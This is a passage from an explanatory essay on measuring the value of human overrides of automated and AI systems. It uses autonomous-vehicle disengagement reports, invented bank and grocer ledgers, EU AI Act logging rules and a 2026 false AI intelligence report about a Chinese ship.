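For years the public had much cruder figures. From 2014, California required companies with testing permits to report their takeovers, or "disengagements", every year. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) says that the reports were not designed for comparing companies. People could easily have compared them anyway by dividing each company's miles by its takeovers.

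Suppose two companies each drive a million miles. The first tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt, and they do so 1,000 times, preventing five collisions. The second company's drivers take over only 50 times. They prevent five collisions and are too late to prevent another five. The second company reports a twentieth as many takeovers, but its software would have caused twice as many collisions. A company could therefore improve its score by telling its drivers to be less careful.

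Companies may also have counted different things, since official documents differ on what the rule required. Waymo's 2020 paper counts every time the self-driving mode switches off, and says that California's definition is narrower. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) also describes a disengagement more narrowly, as a response to a failure or a need for safety. But according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, companies had to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones.

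The reports also left out most of the largest operator's driving because they did not cover cars with a deployment permit, which allows commercial service. According to the Assembly's paper, Waymo, the only company with such a permit for driverless cars, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Companies with testing permits drove just over 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, and nearly half of those miles were in cars with no driver who could take over.

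California's Department of Motor Vehicles ended disengagement reports in April 2026, saying they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies now have to report crashes, mileage and system failures for both test cars and deployed ones. They must also report when a driverless car gets stuck in traffic and a person has to drive or retrieve it, and how long it was stuck. For test cars, they must also report hard braking on faster roads.

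These figures are harder to distort through cautious driving, but they don't include replays, and they may miss the takeovers that matter most. Companies must report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or a degraded system. Hard braking counts only while the car is driving itself. If the software is working normally but misjudges a cyclist, and the safety driver brakes in time, the takeover may not appear in any required report.

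## What a fair accounting would have to count

California's disengagement reports counted a takeover that prevented a crash the same as one that prevented nothing. A fair account has to weigh each override by the harm it prevented or caused. It also has to record each time a person deferred to the system, because letting a dangerous error through is also a decision.

### The ledger

For each decision, the ledger compares the loss that occurred with the loss under the other choice. Suppose a bank's software approves a payment of $5,000 to a fraudster and a clerk stops it. The bank loses nothing instead of $5,000, so the override is worth $5,000. If the payment was genuine and the delay costs the customer $1,000, the override is worth −$1,000. The net value of letting people override the system is then

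V = Σ (loss if the person had deferred − loss that occurred) − C

The sum covers every override. C is the burden of running the checks, including the time staff spend on decisions they leave unchanged and the delays caused by false alarms. Each item should appear only once, so a delay already counted as the loss from a harmful override stays out of C.

Errors that people let through go in a separate list, each measured as the loss that occurred minus the loss that would have occurred if the person had overridden the system. They don't reduce V, because the bank would have suffered the same losses if nobody had been allowed to override the system. They show how much more the checks could achieve. But if managers buy worse software because a person will be watching it, some of the resulting losses are a cost of relying on people and belong in C.

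The table applies the ledger to two invented organisations, a bank and a grocer, that each make 10,000 decisions and override 1,000 of them. The bank has the same mix of rescues, harmful overrides and useless ones as the invented record near the beginning. At the grocer, software decides how much stock to order and managers can change the amount.

| | Bank | Grocer |
|---|---|---|
| Rescues | 200, saving $5,000 each | 800, saving $200 each |
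| Harmful overrides | 300, costing $1,000 each | 100, costing $3,000 each |
| Useless overrides | 500 | 100 |
| Total from overrides | +$700,000 | −$140,000 |
| Checking 10,000 decisions at $20 each | −$200,000 | −$200,000 |
| Delay from useless overrides at $100 each | −$50,000 | −$10,000 |
| **Net value** | **+$450,000** | **−$350,000** |
| Listed separately: errors let through | 100, costing $500,000 | 20, costing $4,000 |

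The bank's clerks are well worth having even though only 20% of their overrides are rescues. The grocer loses money on its managers' checks despite their 80% success rate. Preventing all 100 of their harmful overrides would still leave the grocer $50,000 short, because checking every order costs more than the rescues save. To break even, it would also have to check fewer orders.

The bank's result depends heavily on the $5,000, which is an estimate of losses that never happened. If the average rescue saved less than $2,750, the net value would be negative. A fair ledger would give a range for every loss that nobody saw. The range is narrow for a sales forecast, because the company has the software's original figure. It can be very wide for a detained defendant, as the studies of judges showed.

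The ledger also compares people only with the system they are checking. If a $10,000 software fix would catch most of the fraud, the bank should compare its clerks with the fixed software.

### Disasters too rare to average

Suppose operators at a group of chemical plants have overridden the automatic controls 5,000 times. Their ordinary overrides lose an average of $10,000 each after all costs, or $50 million in total. An explosion would cost $1 billion.

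The average override lost $10,000 if none of them prevented an explosion, but gained $190,000 if one did. One case in 5,000 therefore determines whether the operators appear to waste money or save it, and adding more ordinary cases to the record does little to settle the question.

The overrides break even if one in 100,000 prevents an explosion. By the rule of three used for the missile warnings, a record of 5,000 overrides with no prevented explosion is compatible with a rate of up to 1 in 1,667, which is 60 times the break-even rate. It would take 300,000 overrides with no prevented explosion to bring the upper limit down to 1 in 100,000. If one of the 5,000 overrides did prevent an explosion, the record still wouldn't show whether they break even, because the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900, which includes the break-even rate.

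Even that one case is uncertain, because somebody has to judge whether the explosion would have happened. If the chance was 5%, the override was worth $50 million in expectation, which exactly cancels the losses on all the others. The two invented estimates for Petrov's alarm, 1 in 2,000 and about 1 in 3, are on opposite sides of 5%. Because of a case like his, people who agreed about every ordinary override could still disagree about whether the total is positive or negative.

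The probability has to come from outside the record. Engineers can estimate how often a sensor fails and how often its backup fails at the same time, much as Wald needed to know where bullets strike. They also have to estimate the probability of disasters that overrides could cause, not just those they could prevent. An operator who switches off a safety system that was working correctly could blow up the plant, and a record with no explosions gives little evidence about either risk.

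### Override power as insurance

People can defend the power to override a system as a form of insurance. A homeowner who never has a fire loses money on premiums every year but still had a good reason to buy the policy. By the same reasoning, override power can be worth keeping despite the losses on ordinary overrides, because it protects against a system error so bad that nobody could recover from it.

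Comparing override power to insurance is a good answer to anyone who wants to remove human control only because the average override does harm. The answer holds even if the record contains no great rescue. But override power is less reliable than insurance, because it helps only if a person recognises the error and acts in time.

Let f be the number of disastrous system errors expected per year, h the share of them that people would catch (the hit rate), and L the loss from each one. The yearly benefit of override power is then

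f × h × L

For override power to pay for itself, this has to exceed the yearly cost of the checks and bad overrides, plus the expected loss from any disasters that overrides cause. Someone who must avoid ruin may reasonably pay more than the expected benefit, as homeowners do for insurance. That doesn't justify the expense if h is close to zero, because override power then gives almost no protection.

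The insurance argument justifies a safeguard only if the losses it is expected to prevent exceed its cost. The usual objection is that the argument can justify any safeguard, because almost any cost looks small next to a large enough disaster. Suppose the system makes a disastrous error once in 100 years, the disaster costs $1 billion, and each reviewer costs $1 million a year, including the cost of bad overrides. A reviewer who catches 90% of such errors is worth $9 million a year. Adding a colleague who catches half of what the reviewer misses raises the hit rate by only five percentage points, which is worth $500,000 a year, or half of what the colleague costs. The colleague is therefore not worth hiring, even though $1 million is small next to a $1 billion disaster.

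The same argument can support limiting human discretion. A lock that stops a submarine captain from arming a nuclear torpedo without a code from headquarters also imposes little burden and protects against catastrophe, and it works by taking a decision away from a person.

The reply doesn't refute the insurance argument, but the argument's supporters need to estimate the downside and the hit rate for each type of case. For example, American officers would probably have found the false missile alarms of 1979 and 1980 much harder to reject if satellites and radars had also shown an attack. A single average for "missile warnings" would hide that difference.

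Organisations can measure the hit rate even for disasters that have never happened, by planting false outputs in drills. If staff catch 29 planted errors out of 29, we can be 95% confident that they would catch at least 90% of errors like those. The hit rate may be lower in real use, because staff who know they are in a drill will look harder, and planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones software makes. The frequency of disastrous errors, f, is much harder to estimate, and for nuclear warnings it will probably stay a rough guess.

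### What to record, and when

Most of the records examined so far can't support a fair accounting of overrides because somebody wrote down too little or did so too late. The table lists what an organisation would need for one.

| When | What to record | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Before the person sees the output, in a sample of cases | The person's own answer | Shows what the person would have done without the system |
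| When the system produces its output | The output, the software version and the data it used | Allows a replay of the alternative |
| At the decision | Override or deferral, the reason, and how likely the person thinks it is that the system is wrong | Fixes the reasoning before anyone knows the result |
| After the outcome | What happened, and whether a later check would have caught the error anyway | Separates rescues from useless overrides |
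| Months later | A random audit of overrides and deferrals | Estimates the errors that nobody noticed |

The person has to give the reason in their own words, not pick a stock phrase from a menu like the one in the Alabama hospital's software. Writing an explanation takes time, so an organisation might ask for one only in a random sample of routine cases. In an emergency, nobody can type. Petrov had no hand free for his logbook, and a voice recording would have settled several questions that historians still argue about.

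There are too many deferrals to examine one by one, so the audit should use a random sample. Suppose the bank's auditors check 20% of the 1,000 overrides and 2% of the 9,000 deferrals. Each override in the sample then stands for five, and each deferral for 50. If the auditors find two errors among the 180 deferrals they check, they estimate that 100 errors were let through. Wald made the same correction for missing aircraft, but the auditors know the chance of a case being recorded because they chose it. The estimate is still rough, since two errors in the sample are compatible with a total of anywhere from about 12 to 360. An organisation that cares about missed errors therefore has to audit many more deferrals or concentrate on the riskiest kinds.

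An organisation should have one reviewer judge whether a decision was reasonable and another estimate what it gained or lost. The first should see only what the person making the decision could have known, and should review a mix of cases that turned out well and badly. The second has to know the outcome. A single reviewer who does both will find it hard to keep the outcome from influencing the judgment. Written criteria don't remove the need to estimate gains and losses, as the hospital reviews of drug alerts showed.

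When both options are acceptable, an organisation could also choose at random between the person's decision and the system's. A shop could do this with stock orders and learn more in a month than from years of override records.

### What the EU AI Act requires

European law will soon require part of this record. The EU AI Act sets special duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including AI used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. According to the National Law Review, these duties were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers. The dates apply to the companies and agencies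 that use the systems and to their suppliers.

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, so that people can trace risks and monitor how the systems work. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. The supplier must also design the system to help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Suppliers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

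| A fair record needs | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| The system's output | Automatic logs, though for most systems the Act doesn't list exactly what they must contain |
| Every override and deferral | The power to override, but no general duty to record its use |
| The person's reason | No general duty. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the logs must show who verified a match |
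| Outcomes | Suppliers must monitor performance and report serious incidents |
| Random audits by reviewers who don't know the outcome | No specific duty |

An organisation could therefore comply fully and still not know how often its staff overrode the system or whether they were right to. The six-month minimum is also too short to check many predictions. The Colorado child-protection score, for example, predicted removals from home over two years.

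The duty to report serious incidents has the same bias as accident investigation. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm that resulted, so no report is required when a person catches an error in time to prevent that harm.

The delay leaves time to fill some of these gaps. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that a European committee is still writing the technical standards, and that a supplier who follows them will be presumed to comply with the Act. A standard requiring suppliers to log each override and deferral in the same format would take little extra work, because the software already detects whether the user accepted its output.

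### The false report about a Chinese ship

The Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so even in Europe it would not have covered the best-known AI near miss of 2026. In September, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that the false report about a Chinese ship had circulated across the American military that spring.

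*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, summarises CNN's account of how the error began. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to combine public information with secret signals intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the cargo was parts for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a report. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the report was formatted like any other, and commanders treated it as accurate.

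Keating did not say how the error came to light, but other summaries of the CNN story give a little more detail. The Maritime Executive writes that officials examined the report more closely before the operation, worked out that AI had produced its contents, and found the mistake about the cargo. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with discovering that AI had generated the report. Feng describes the person who wrote the report in almost the same way, so the newspaper may have confused the two.

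| Ledger entry | Known | Not known |
|---|---|---|
| The system's output | A chatbot misidentified the cargo | Which chatbot, what it wrote, and whether it expressed any doubt |
| Deferrals | The analyst accepted the answer and commanders acted on the report | Whether anyone had doubts earlier |
| The override | Officials looked again and stopped the operation | Who asked for a second look, and why |
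| The alternative | Aircraft were in the air and teams were preparing to board | Whether the boarding would have gone ahead, and how China would have responded |
| The denominator | Similar errors had happened before | How many, and how many of them people caught |

The most important missing fact is why the report got a second look. If officers examine the sources behind every report before they board a ship, the check is dependable and would probably catch the next error too. But if one officer happened to find a sentence odd, the operation was stopped by luck. The two explanations imply very different rates of catching errors, and nothing made public so far shows which is correct.

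It is also unclear how much harm the override prevented. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". A boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident, as The Maritime Executive says, but war would have required further steps, such as a fight on board or a Chinese military response. The boarding party would presumably have found no nuclear components. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources and did not specify the ship's real cargo or destination. US Central Command did not immediately comment.

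A fair count includes the analyst and the commanders, whom critics of human oversight can cite, as well as the officials who stopped the operation, whom its defenders can cite.

Three senators have asked for something close to a denominator. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons want inspectors general to find out whether other significant failures of AI-assisted targeting went undisclosed. This would be a real improvement, but a search for significant failures would still miss errors that analysts quietly caught and true AI findings that officials wrongly rejected. The senators also want standards that keep every AI-generated error out of the intelligence that agencies circulate. A fair accounting would have to weigh the benefit of that rule against the delay it causes, since a ship that really was carrying nuclear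 parts might get away during the checks.

It isn't clear who in the Pentagon would keep these records. CNN's sources said the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it selects targets. The office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

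The senators' letter also cites a missile strike in Minab, Iran, that hit a school and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Whether it belongs on the list of errors that people let through is in dispute. The senators refer to reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former officials and people familiar with the campaign who blame human error. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators found two main failures: computer systems that did not share information, and a missed note from an intelligence analyst saying the target was a school. If that is right, a person had the correct information but it never reached the people who approved the strike, and a log of final decisions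 would record only a deferral.

### Benefits outside the ledger

Some reasons for keeping people in charge have little to do with outcomes. A defendant can ask a judge for reasons and appeal against them, and a patient's family can hold a doctor responsible. Even if a formula made slightly better decisions, people might reasonably want those decisions made by someone who has to answer for them.

Holding a person accountable does little good unless they have enough time, information and authority to decide differently. Without these, the person mainly serves to take the blame, as Petrov believed he was meant to after the 1983 alarm. An analyst who signs a hundred AI-assisted reports a day is formally accountable for them but could not have checked them all.

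Putting a dollar value on accountability would give a false sense of precision. It is better to use the ledger to show what accountability costs. If the grocer's managers cost $350,000 a year more than they save, the owner can ask whether having a person to answer for the orders is worth that much. It almost certainly isn't for groceries, but many people would accept a considerable loss of accuracy to have a person answer for jail sentences.

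Overrides can also have later benefits that the record misses. A clerk who explains why an output looked wrong may help engineers fix a fault, even if that override made no difference. People who never override anything may lose the ability to do so, although nobody has shown how many overrides it takes to stay in practice.

### How scoring changes the decisions

A ledger can also change the behaviour it measures. Suppose the bank rewards clerks for their success rate, so they override only when they are almost certain. The 1,000 overrides fall to 150, of which 100 are rescues, 20 are harmful and 30 are useless. The success rate rises from 20% to 67%, but the net value falls from $450,000 to $277,000 because the clerks let through another 100 frauds.

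Blame has a similar effect. Let x be the chance that the system is wrong, A the loss from letting its error through, and B the loss from a harmful override. Overriding is the better choice when

x > B / (A + B)

If an error let through costs $9,000 (A) and a harmful override costs $1,000 (B), people should override whenever the chance of an error is above 10%. But suppose they get the full blame for a harmful override and only a tenth of the blame for an error they let through, because everyone else blames the machine. To them, A is then only $900, so they will override only when the chance of an error is above 53%. When the chance is between 10% and 53%, they will defer to protect themselves, even though they should override. The mock-jury studies of radiologists suggest that people can be blamed for defying a correct AI, but they don't show how large the gap in blame between the two mistakes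 is in practice.

Praise can also lead people to override too often. Staff who get a bonus for each rescue have a reason to override more and to describe useless overrides as narrow escapes. Scoring judges on their visible mistakes would encourage them to detain more people.

Using AI may make people less willing to disagree with it, even when their overrides aren't scored. Defense One (2026) quotes a warning that AI can discourage experienced analysts from using the "gut feeling" strategies they need to spot rare exceptions. It also describes Wharton research in which people relied on an AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong. If scoring added to this pressure, uncertain overrides, such as Petrov's, would be the most likely to disappear.

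An organisation can reduce these effects by scoring deferrals as strictly as overrides and by judging people on what they knew at the time. It can also keep the record away from managers who decide on pay and discipline, much as NASA collects pilots' reports so that they don't go to the regulator. This weakens accountability, because nobody can then use the record against a careless reviewer. A workable compromise is to publish results for teams and types of case, and to open an individual's file only when someone who doesn't know the outcome finds the decision reckless.
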